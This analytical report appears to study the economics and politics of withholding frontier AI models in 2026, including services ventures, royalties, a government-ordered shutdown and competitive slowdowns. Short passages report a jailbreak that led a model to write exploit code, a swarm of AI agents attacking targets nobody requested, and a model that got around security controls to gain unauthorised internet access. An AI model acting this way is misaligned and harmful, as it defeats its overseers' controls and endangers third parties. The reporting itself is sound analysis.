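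Anthropic charges for the scan in a less unusual way. It supplies the chips, and the customer pays the standard token rates whether or not the scan finds anything useful. The customer also pays its own engineers to check the resulting list. Under the definition Peterson uses, selling a tool by usage still counts as selling access.

Charging for results would move much of the risk to Anthropic. Suppose it charged $1,000 for each flaw that an independent expert confirmed. At the 94.2% confirmation rate that Anthropic reports for its open-source findings, 100 reports would bring in $94,200. At the rate for curl, where 15 of the 34 reports described real vulnerabilities, 100 reports would bring in about $44,100. Anthropic would spend the same on compute in both cases, so it would have good reason to check the reports before sending them. A customer with overworked engineers might pay more for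 checked reports.

In principle, a developer could sell such results from a model that nobody outside the company can use. This suits jobs that a customer can describe in advance and check afterwards, such as running a scan or translating old software into a new programming language. It suits programmers and lawyers much less, because they usually want to ask follow-up questions and change the task as they go.

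### Services companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have also invested in companies that install AI for customers. On May 11, 2026, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business that it controls and mostly owns. The company's staff redesign customers' work around AI. Outside investors share in the returns. Peterson cites Axios reporting that they receive a minimum return of 17.5%, with a cap on profits, and an earlier report that they can leave after five years with a guarantee from OpenAI.

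Those terms could greatly affect how much OpenAI keeps. If 17.5% is a total return, investors who put in $100 must get back at least $117.50. If it is an annual rate that compounds over five years, they must get back about $224. The public reports do not show which is right or how high the cap is, so Peterson does not try to estimate the cost. If OpenAI has guaranteed the investors' exit, it also bears much of the loss if the business does poorly.

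A week earlier, Anthropic announced a services company with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs that would build and install custom AI systems for mid-sized businesses. Peterson cites press reports that Anthropic has a minority stake and committed to invest roughly $300 million. Anthropic's announcement did not specify its stake, and its exact share and rights remain unverified.

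A minority owner cannot count the company's sales as its own. It earns money only if the company pays out profits or if it sells its stake for more than it paid. Suppose Anthropic owns 20% of a new company that charges customers $1 billion in a year, makes $100 million in profit and pays all of it out. Anthropic would get $20 million from its stake. If the company also spent $200 million on Claude, Anthropic would take in ten times as much from selling tokens, before the cost of serving them. The main purpose of such a venture may well be to sell more access.

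Anthropic's other spending fits this explanation. It has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to build AI systems alongside customers. Peterson presumes the company hopes to recover some of the money through higher spending on access. The approach only works with models that customers can use. A bank that reorganises its call centre around Claude needs access to Claude every day, so a services company is of little use to a developer that withholds all its strong models.

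### The Accenture comparison

Accenture, a large consulting firm that installs technology for other companies, gives an idea of how much a successful services business can earn. In its 2025 financial year, it had $69.7 billion in revenue and $10.9 billion in cash left after paying for operations, property and equipment.

Peterson compares that with the annual cash flow that OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations. In his reference case, OpenAI needs about $330 billion and Anthropic about $367 billion. A services business that generated as much cash as Accenture would supply roughly 3% of what either developer needs.

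The comparison depends on demanding assumptions about the valuations. AI may also make services much more profitable by replacing some of the labour. Accenture kept about 16 cents in cash from each dollar of revenue, while the software company ServiceNow kept about 35 cents. A services business with Accenture's revenue and ServiceNow's margin would generate about $24 billion in cash, around 7% of what either developer needs in the reference case.

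Building a business the size of Accenture would roughly double Anthropic's sales from their third-quarter 2026 rate, but would still leave the company far short of the cash flow in Peterson's reference case. Accenture's revenue for the year was slightly more than four times Anthropic's revenue for that quarter.

### Royalties, milestone payments and ownership

A developer whose model helps discover a drug or a material could take a share of the proceeds. It might get a royalty (a percentage of sales) or milestone payments, due when the project reaches an agreed stage such as the start of a clinical trial. It could also own part of the business. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing, intellectual property agreements and prices tied to outcomes for scientific work.

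OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, shows how little is known about such deals. GPT-5 proposed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out. The partners reported cutting the production cost of one protein system by 40%. Ginkgo then announced and began selling a mix of chemicals based on the work. Neither company has published terms that would entitle OpenAI to a share of the sales.

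Anthropic reportedly brought some of this work in-house in April 2026 by buying Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up, for $400 million. As the owner, Anthropic would keep the profit from any discovery it developed itself, but it also pays the scientists. Peterson found no drug candidate, medicine sales or outside royalties connected with the purchase.

He compiled his inventory from 61 public documents, including announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic between January 2025 and October 6, 2026. He did not specifically search for routine customer and partnership agreements, so he could have missed a royalty clause in an ordinary contract. The table draws on his inventory and adds Claude Security.

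| Arrangement | Who sells | Who bears the cost | What the developer can claim | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrive Holdings, December 2025 | Thrive's accounting and IT businesses | Those businesses | Returns on OpenAI's stake | Size of the stake and OpenAI's share of profits |
| Ginkgo, February 2026 | Ginkgo | Ginkgo for the product; division of research costs unknown | No known claim for OpenAI | Any royalty or ownership terms |
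| Coefficient Bio, April 2026 | Nobody yet | Anthropic | Full ownership | Products and plans for sale |
| Services company with Blackstone and others, May 2026 | The new company | The new company and its investors, including Anthropic | Returns on a reported minority stake | Exact share and rights |
| OpenAI Deployment Company, May 2026 | The new company | The company, its investors and possibly OpenAI as guarantor | What remains after outside investors' returns | How the minimum return and profit cap work |
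| Claude Security with Mythos 5, August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic for compute; customers for checking and repairs | Token fees at standard rates | Number of customers and revenue |

Other AI companies have disclosed somewhat more. XtalPi, which combines AI with laboratory robots, expected more than $135 million in research fees over five years from an agreement with GCL covering new energy materials. It also reported a 30% stake in a separate materials company. Such fees pay for the research while it is under way. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of Google DeepMind, has its own drug candidates, so it could earn far more from a successful medicine, but it also has to pay for testing, regulatory approval and marketing.

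The long wait makes royalties less valuable than they sound. Suppose a model helps design a medicine that has a 10% chance of reaching the market. If it succeeds, it has sales of $1 billion a year for ten years, starting ten years from now, and the developer gets 3%, or $30 million a year. At a discount rate of 15%, the rate in Peterson's reference case, those ten payments are worth about $43 million today if the medicine succeeds. The 90% chance of failure reduces this to about $4.3 million.

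The developer would earn the same amount by selling about 300 billion tokens at the average price of Mythos 5.2 worked out earlier. A large research programme might use that many, and the drug company would pay for them whether or not the medicine worked. A developer could ask for both token fees and a royalty, but even hundreds of such royalties would add nothing to its revenue next year.

### Who captures the gains

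The developer may also struggle to negotiate a good share. In a 1986 article that Peterson draws on, the economist David Teece argued that an innovator may lose much of the profit from an invention to the owners of the assets needed to bring it to market, such as factories and distribution networks. In medicine, these assets include the staff and hospital contacts needed to run clinical trials.

Bargaining power depends on which side is easier to replace. Suppose a promising molecule is worth $100 million, and any of three developers' models could have designed it, but only one drug company has the equipment to make it. The drug company can make the developers compete until one accepts little more than the cost of its tokens. If instead only one model could have designed the molecule and five drug companies could make it, the developer can hold out for most of the $100 million.

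Withholding a model may therefore help a developer negotiate, because a drug company cannot simply buy the same model at the listed price. The advantage lasts only until a rival has an equally good model, which Anthropic expected to take 6 to 12 months from June 2026. Because a clinical programme takes much longer, the developer would need to secure its royalty by contract at the start, when neither side knows whether the molecule works. The drug company might prefer to wait for a cheaper model.

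Partners may also decide to build their own AI. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, ended its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025 to use models it developed itself. Peterson contrasts this with Ginkgo, where GPT-5 could propose laboratory experiments without modification. Figure wanted AI that it could keep adapting to its robots. A developer is more likely to lose its share when a partner needs that control over the model.

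### Will developers restrict the API?

A developer can avoid some of these negotiations by selling its own products directly to users. In June 2026, shortly after the release of Fable 5, Ben Thompson predicted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that Anthropic would increasingly offer its models' abilities through products tailored to particular kinds of work. He also expected it to start restricting the API, citing safety as the reason.

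Thompson argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have lost tens of billions of dollars developing models that open-source rivals, mainly in China, then distil and offer for much less. If the models become interchangeable, customers will choose on price. He thinks the best position is to own the product people use for their daily work, because they find it hard to leave. Software companies hold this position now, and he expects the developers to compete with them for it.

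The developers also want data on how people use their models, which can help them train better ones. Stratechery cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of tokens for Codex, OpenAI's programming product. Thompson believes developers offer such large discounts in major part to get this data. Anthropic had also begun to retain business customers' data for safety reasons, and he suspected that it would eventually train on that data if the new policy did not drive many of those customers away.

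Anthropic seems unlikely to restrict the API soon, because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Some of that revenue probably came from Anthropic's own tools, so the share at risk is smaller, but it is still likely to be large. Huxiu reports that more than 11,900 customers were spending over $100,000 and that net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. If Anthropic restricted the API, it would turn away some of the fastest-growing spending in the industry, and OpenAI would welcome those customers.

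Large customers can also resist. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has urged companies to build AI systems around their own data so they can replace one general model with another. Thompson replied that companies which accept Anthropic's data terms might get better results. But Anthropic relaxed those terms within a quarter, after Microsoft and other customers objected.

The evidence since June is mostly against Thompson's prediction. Anthropic has sold each new Fable model through the API and cut its prices, and it lets more people apply for Mythos than it did in the spring. An API change in Fable 5.1 restricted what new accounts can do, but its purpose was to prevent distillation. The prediction fits the most dangerous abilities much better. Companies that do not qualify for Mythos can use it through Claude Security, and Anthropic does not yet approve outside products that let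 users instruct the model.

A developer can also favour its own products without closing the API. If a subscriber gets $8,000 worth of tokens for $200, an outside company that pays list price for the same tokens will find it very hard to compete with Claude's own apps. Thompson may therefore be right about where developers are heading even if the API stays open.

### Moves that began before April 2026

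Most of these ventures came before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so they cannot be a response to it. OpenAI and SoftBank announced a joint venture to sell AI to Japanese companies in February 2025. OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings, Friar's proposals and the work with Ginkgo all came between December 2025 and February 2026. News of the Coefficient Bio purchase appeared on April 3, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

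The two services companies followed in May, but the timing is probably a coincidence. OpenAI and Anthropic launched them within a week of each other, although only Anthropic was then withholding its leading general-purpose model. Deals with several large investors also tend to take months to negotiate. A simpler explanation is that both developers wanted businesses to buy more AI, and many businesses need help before they can use it widely.

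Anthropic would have used its best models for research even if it had not withheld them, as it has done with earlier versions of Claude since 2023. Withholding them lengthened the period in which its staff had a better model than the public. For Mythos Preview, that period included the nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale.

Claude Security with Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a product that exists because a model is withheld, since it lets companies buy the restricted model's findings without getting access to the model. Peterson lists no deal that gives a drug company exclusive use of a withheld model in return for a royalty. Such a deal would be stronger evidence of a new business model.

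## When a government decides who may buy

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose the date, the customers and the price. In June, the US government decided when and to whom Anthropic could sell its newest models, and the company learned of the decision on the evening it took effect.

A developer that chooses to restrict a model can move chips to other models beforehand, warn customers, and charge a high price to the few it approves. When a government imposes the restriction, officials decide when it starts and ends, and the developer cannot easily build the risk into its prices because it does not know how often such orders will come.

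### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, a week before Fable 5 went on sale. The White House had scheduled the signing for May 21 but called it off at the last minute because the president and his advisers had concerns and technology executives objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A leaked draft gave the government access to new models for 90 days before release, but the final order cut this to a maximum of 30 days.

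The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities exceed a set threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get it next.

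In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports and law firms often described them as a review before public release. Under such a rule, a full review could have delayed Mythos Preview's launch to its first Glasswing partners from April 7 to May 7, and the public would have waited beyond that date.

A month is about a twelfth to a sixth of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic, in June, expected its rivals to need. But a developer that knows about the review in advance can spend the month finishing its safeguards and preparing its chips, so the real delay may be much shorter. The order also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing them.

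### How a rule about foreigners stopped domestic sales

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees.

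The directive allowed sales to Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show it. Checking is even harder with the API. If a shop puts Claude on its website, Anthropic has no direct relationship with the people who type in questions. Large companies with employee accounts also usually have some foreign staff.

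Anthropic had to exclude users who were not American but could not tell who they were, so it could comply only by excluding everyone, even if most users were American. It switched both models off that day and kept selling its other models.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans. Vetted access makes this easier, though the developer would still need to know which of a customer's employees use the model.

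### The report from Amazon

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Press reports differ on whether Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, went first to Anthropic or to the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

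Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also write the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

### Access returns in stages

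On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got it back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government on their behalf.

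The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned before Fable 5, which had more. This may be because the government could approve a list of known organisations to use that version, whereas anyone could buy Fable 5.

On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two cheaper models. It had planned to open them to everyone. At the government's request, it instead offered all three to a small group of partners, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the number of partners at roughly 20.

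OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a blunter memo to staff, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI assessed Sol as below the Critical level for cybersecurity. The preview also delayed Terra, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. However, OpenAI reported that the cyber skills of all three models had improved.

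The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. OpenAI began selling Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Any customer | Approved Glasswing partners | Not yet launched |
| June 12 to 26 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet launched |
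| June 26 to 30 | Nobody | Over 100 US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 to 8 | Any customer | Approved organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| From July 9 | Any customer | Approved organisations | Any customer |

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set up teams to work on the government's priorities. It also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. While chips are scarce, this allocation leaves Anthropic with less compute to sell or use itself.

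### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic's announcements of the shutdown and of Fable 5's return give no figure for lost sales or refunds, and its accounts allow only a rough estimate. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, or about $127 million a day, which comes to $2.3 billion over the 18 full days without Fable 5. If customers would have spent a fifth of that on Fable 5, its sales would have been about $460 million. The one-fifth share is invented, because Anthropic has not published the real one.

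If all those customers had moved the same work to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million. It could have recovered some of this by selling the spare chip capacity to other Opus customers, if enough of them were waiting. If the customers had gone to a competitor, Anthropic could have lost the full $460 million. The larger loss would have been only about 4% of the quarter's revenue.

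The timing probably limited the damage. Few businesses can rebuild a product around a new model in three days, so most still had a working system based on an older one. A similar order six months after launch could stop products that customers rely on. OpenAI's 13-day delay was less disruptive because hardly anyone had started using Sol and customers could still buy GPT-5.5.

Some customers were without Fable 5 for longer than the controls lasted. The model returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on July 1, but the company said only that it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such marketplaces. Other resellers also had to stop selling the model. One of them, the web-hosting company Vercel, told customers it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening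 Fable 5 to the public*.

Subscribers got something close to compensation for the shutdown, which took away the last ten of the 14 days in which they could use Fable 5 at no extra cost. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their subscriptions for another week, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit.

Claims that foreign buyers would leave were forecasts. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg in June that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries, although he thought Europe had no real alternative. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that the restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Both arguments are plausible, since a foreign bank now knows that Washington can cut off its access overnight and may restore it to American companies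 first. But a bank can keep a second supplier ready while still buying from Anthropic, so the effect on sales could be slow and hard to detect.

Anthropic grew more slowly in the following quarter, but this is weak evidence of lasting harm because Fable 5 was on sale throughout and the slowdown has several other possible causes.

### Was the order justified?

Officials argued that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. The fear was reasonable in general, since Anthropic itself had spent the spring warning about Mythos and had conceded that its safeguards could fail. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming everyone but accepted that the warning had some truth to it.

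Many security experts thought the evidence against Fable 5 was far too weak. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He also called the shutdown "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the government wanted to beat China in AI.

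Stamos also organised a letter from dozens of security executives, who argued that any model able to write secure code can find flaws in code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers. In his view, the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery thought that people arguing about the strength of Mythos were missing the point, because if this model was not dangerous enough to justify drastic action, the next one would be, or the one after that. This is a good argument for giving a government some power to stop sales, but it does not justify using that power against a model whose reported misuse was also possible with weaker models. Anthropic similarly supported a power to block unsafe models under a clear and transparent law,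 but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product. If it did, the company said, almost no developer could release a new model.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested a political motive. Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count somewhat against this theory, because they show officials were worried about other developers' models too. Still, Anthropic got the harsher treatment. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, whereas OpenAI agreed to limit Sol before its launch.

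### Licensing in practice

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. It wrote that such government approval should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company accepted the limits on Sol because it thought this was the surest way to reach general sale within weeks.

Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. Conner (2026) uses that term in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and argues the point more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that no single step amounted to a licence, but the order of events made the framework voluntary in name only. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back Sol, the company had just seen what happened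 to Anthropic, and it waited for their approval before releasing the model to the public.

Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion, calling the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing". Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a president doing so in secret and without authority from Congress. He gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested sells its own.

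The description fits June well. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a government licence to provide Fable 5 to foreigners. The months since then are harder to judge. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September and Anthropic has released two more versions of Fable, so the government has not stopped the industry from selling strong models. But outsiders cannot tell whether the developers needed permission, because the rules are secret.

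### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the order's August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, groups on the left and the right were calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the rules, while most developers of open-source models had not had the chance. Large developers can therefore plan their tests and launch dates around the rules, but a small developer may find out late that it has to wait.

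The rules are still not public, despite a lawsuit. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined to produce key documents in early November. Conner noted in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether a developer could share a covered model with foreign governments. Such rules could directly affect sales for Anthropic, whose Glasswing partners come from over 15 countries.

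The technical checks may also become more political. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If test results count for less than a company's relations with the White House, better safeguards will do less to protect the company's revenue.

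### Political risk in Anthropic's share filing

Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public on October 26, lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation among its political risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company is fighting the designation in court. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

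Such protection would be hard to price. Suppose a company spends $1.2 million a year on Fable and would lose $500,000 if the government switched the model off for three weeks. If the company expects a 10% chance of this each year, its expected loss is $50,000 a year, which a discount of about 4% would cover. At a 50% chance, it would need a discount of about 21%. Neither side has much basis for choosing between these probabilities. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

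The record is short, but so far it supports the lower estimate better than the higher one. In June, Linthicum predicted that Anthropic and the administration would soon make up and then clash again six weeks later. Instead, Anthropic went on to sell two more versions of Fable.

Published rules would make the risk easier to manage, even if they were strict. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a 30-day review could delay new capabilities that companies depend on. A business can plan a product around a known delay of a month. It can do much less about an order that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect at once, beyond keeping an older model or another developer's model as a backup.

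## How rivals and open-weight models limit the value of holding back

A developer that withholds a model by choice cannot control when a rival will offer something as good, so its technical lead loses value over time. Cheaper models also take over some of the work that customers might have paid the developer to do.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a finished model would bring in an extra $500 million a month while no rival sells anything as good, and rivals will catch up nine months after it is ready. If the developer sells it at once, the lead is worth 9 × $500 million = $4.5 billion. A two-month delay loses $1 billion of that, or 22%, and a nine-month delay loses all of it. The developer can still sell the model once rivals catch up, but only at competitive prices.

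Some months may bring in more than others. If the extra income starts at $900 million a month and falls by $100 million each month as rivals improve, the total is still $4.5 billion, but a two-month delay costs $1.7 billion (38%). The loss is the same if income instead climbs from $100 million to $900 million a month because customers need time to build the model into their work. With a two-month delay, rivals arrive before the two highest-earning months.

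The developer must also guess when rivals will catch up. If delaying general sale loses a steady $500 million a month in revenue, a two-month delay costs $1 billion whether rivals need six months or twelve, so a wrong guess makes little difference. A nine-month delay is much riskier, because it uses up three quarters of a twelve-month lead and all of a six-month one.

A lead can also fade gradually. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, gives leads on benchmarks a half-life of 6 to 12 months. If the extra income from a lead shrank at the same rate, a two-month delay would cost between 11% and 21% of the total. PitchBook adds that the cost of switching to another supplier does not fade like this. It cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which it credits with 54% of enterprise coding. Customers have built it into the systems that test and release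 their software. A developer can therefore turn a short lead into lasting business, but only if it sells the model while it is still ahead.

### Anthropic's forecast and OpenAI's arrival

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI matched it sooner, selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, to its first customers on September 3, 93 days after the forecast. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many companies, but the first strong competitor probably reduces the value of a lead the most.

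OpenAI's Astra first sold 149 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld its model from the public for 63 of those days, and US export controls kept Fable 5 off sale for another 18. That left 68 days when the public could buy Fable 5 before Astra went on sale. Anthropic's forecast had implied that withholding a model for nine weeks would use up at most a quarter of its lead, but it used up 42% of the lead over OpenAI. This comparison is rough because the two models have different strengths and Glasswing partners had access to Mythos Preview throughout the nine weeks.

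OpenAI's models had considerable hacking ability before Astra went on sale. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Because rivals also keep unreleased models, a developer cannot easily tell how much of its lead remains.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may take longer to catch up. In April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted Alex Stamos as saying that defenders had "something like six months" before they would have to deal with these models. That period ended in October, but coding results from early December, described below, suggest that at least some open-weight models are still well behind.

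### When two developers face the same choice

The cost of waiting also depends on whether the rival waits. Suppose two developers have equally strong and equally dangerous models. If only one sells its model, it earns $500 million a month. If both sell, competition cuts this to $200 million each. Suppose also that each model on sale costs each developer $150 million a month through accidents, stricter regulation and lost public trust, whichever one released it. The table shows one developer's monthly result.

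| | The rival sells | The rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer sells** | $200m − $300m = −$100m | $500m − $150m = $350m |
| **The developer withholds** | −$150m | $0 |

In both columns, the developer does better by selling, and the same is true for its rival. So both sell and each loses $100 million a month, although neither would have lost anything if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the term to the whole race between AI developers. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told colleagues and rivals much the same when he signed a petition for slower development: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

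The dilemma arises only for some amounts of damage. If each release cost each developer less than $100 million a month, both would be better off selling. If it cost more than $200 million, a developer would do better to withhold even if its rival sold. Much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on people outside both companies, so a government might want both to withhold even when both would prefer to sell.

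If safeguards such as filters cut the damage from each release to $20 million without reducing sales, both developers can sell and earn $160 million each. This is probably partly why Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to sell safeguarded versions instead of waiting for each other.

### What Anthropic has promised to do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

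| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
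| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, this promise could cost it a lot of money, perhaps the whole $4.5 billion in the nine-month example. But Anthropic only has to wait while it is ahead, so it has not promised to fall behind.

None of the commitments requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when waiting would be most costly. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Whether it would pause has become a more pressing question because Anthropic announced in an amended share filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold for highly capable models, based on what it expected from future models.

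*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic reduced its commitments in the version of its policy released in February 2026. Previously, they write, the company started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped a commitment to pause when it could not make a model safe enough.

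Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem, but they think Anthropic's policy change makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They add that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

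The February version also removed references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than these commitments required when it restricted Mythos Preview in April, while it was ahead of its rivals.

### Slowing down together

Developers have moved towards a joint slowdown during 2026, at least in public. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, Lawfare reported. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. On September 12, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace even if it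 meant slower growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, giving outside evaluators access to its work much like an employee's. The second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, requires the other developers in democratic countries to take part, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company will likewise accept the evaluators by itself but wants the rest to apply across the industry.

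The outside evaluators matter because a slowdown is hard to check. A company can see whether a rival has put a model on sale, but not whether the rival is training a stronger one or using it in-house to speed up research. A promise to withhold a model from customers is therefore easier to verify than a promise to develop models more slowly, but it does less to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

An agreement between companies not to sell a product may also be illegal without government help, because it may look like a cartel even if the motive is safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

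Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless each taken some steps to slow down on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training run for its next model until at least January 2027. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

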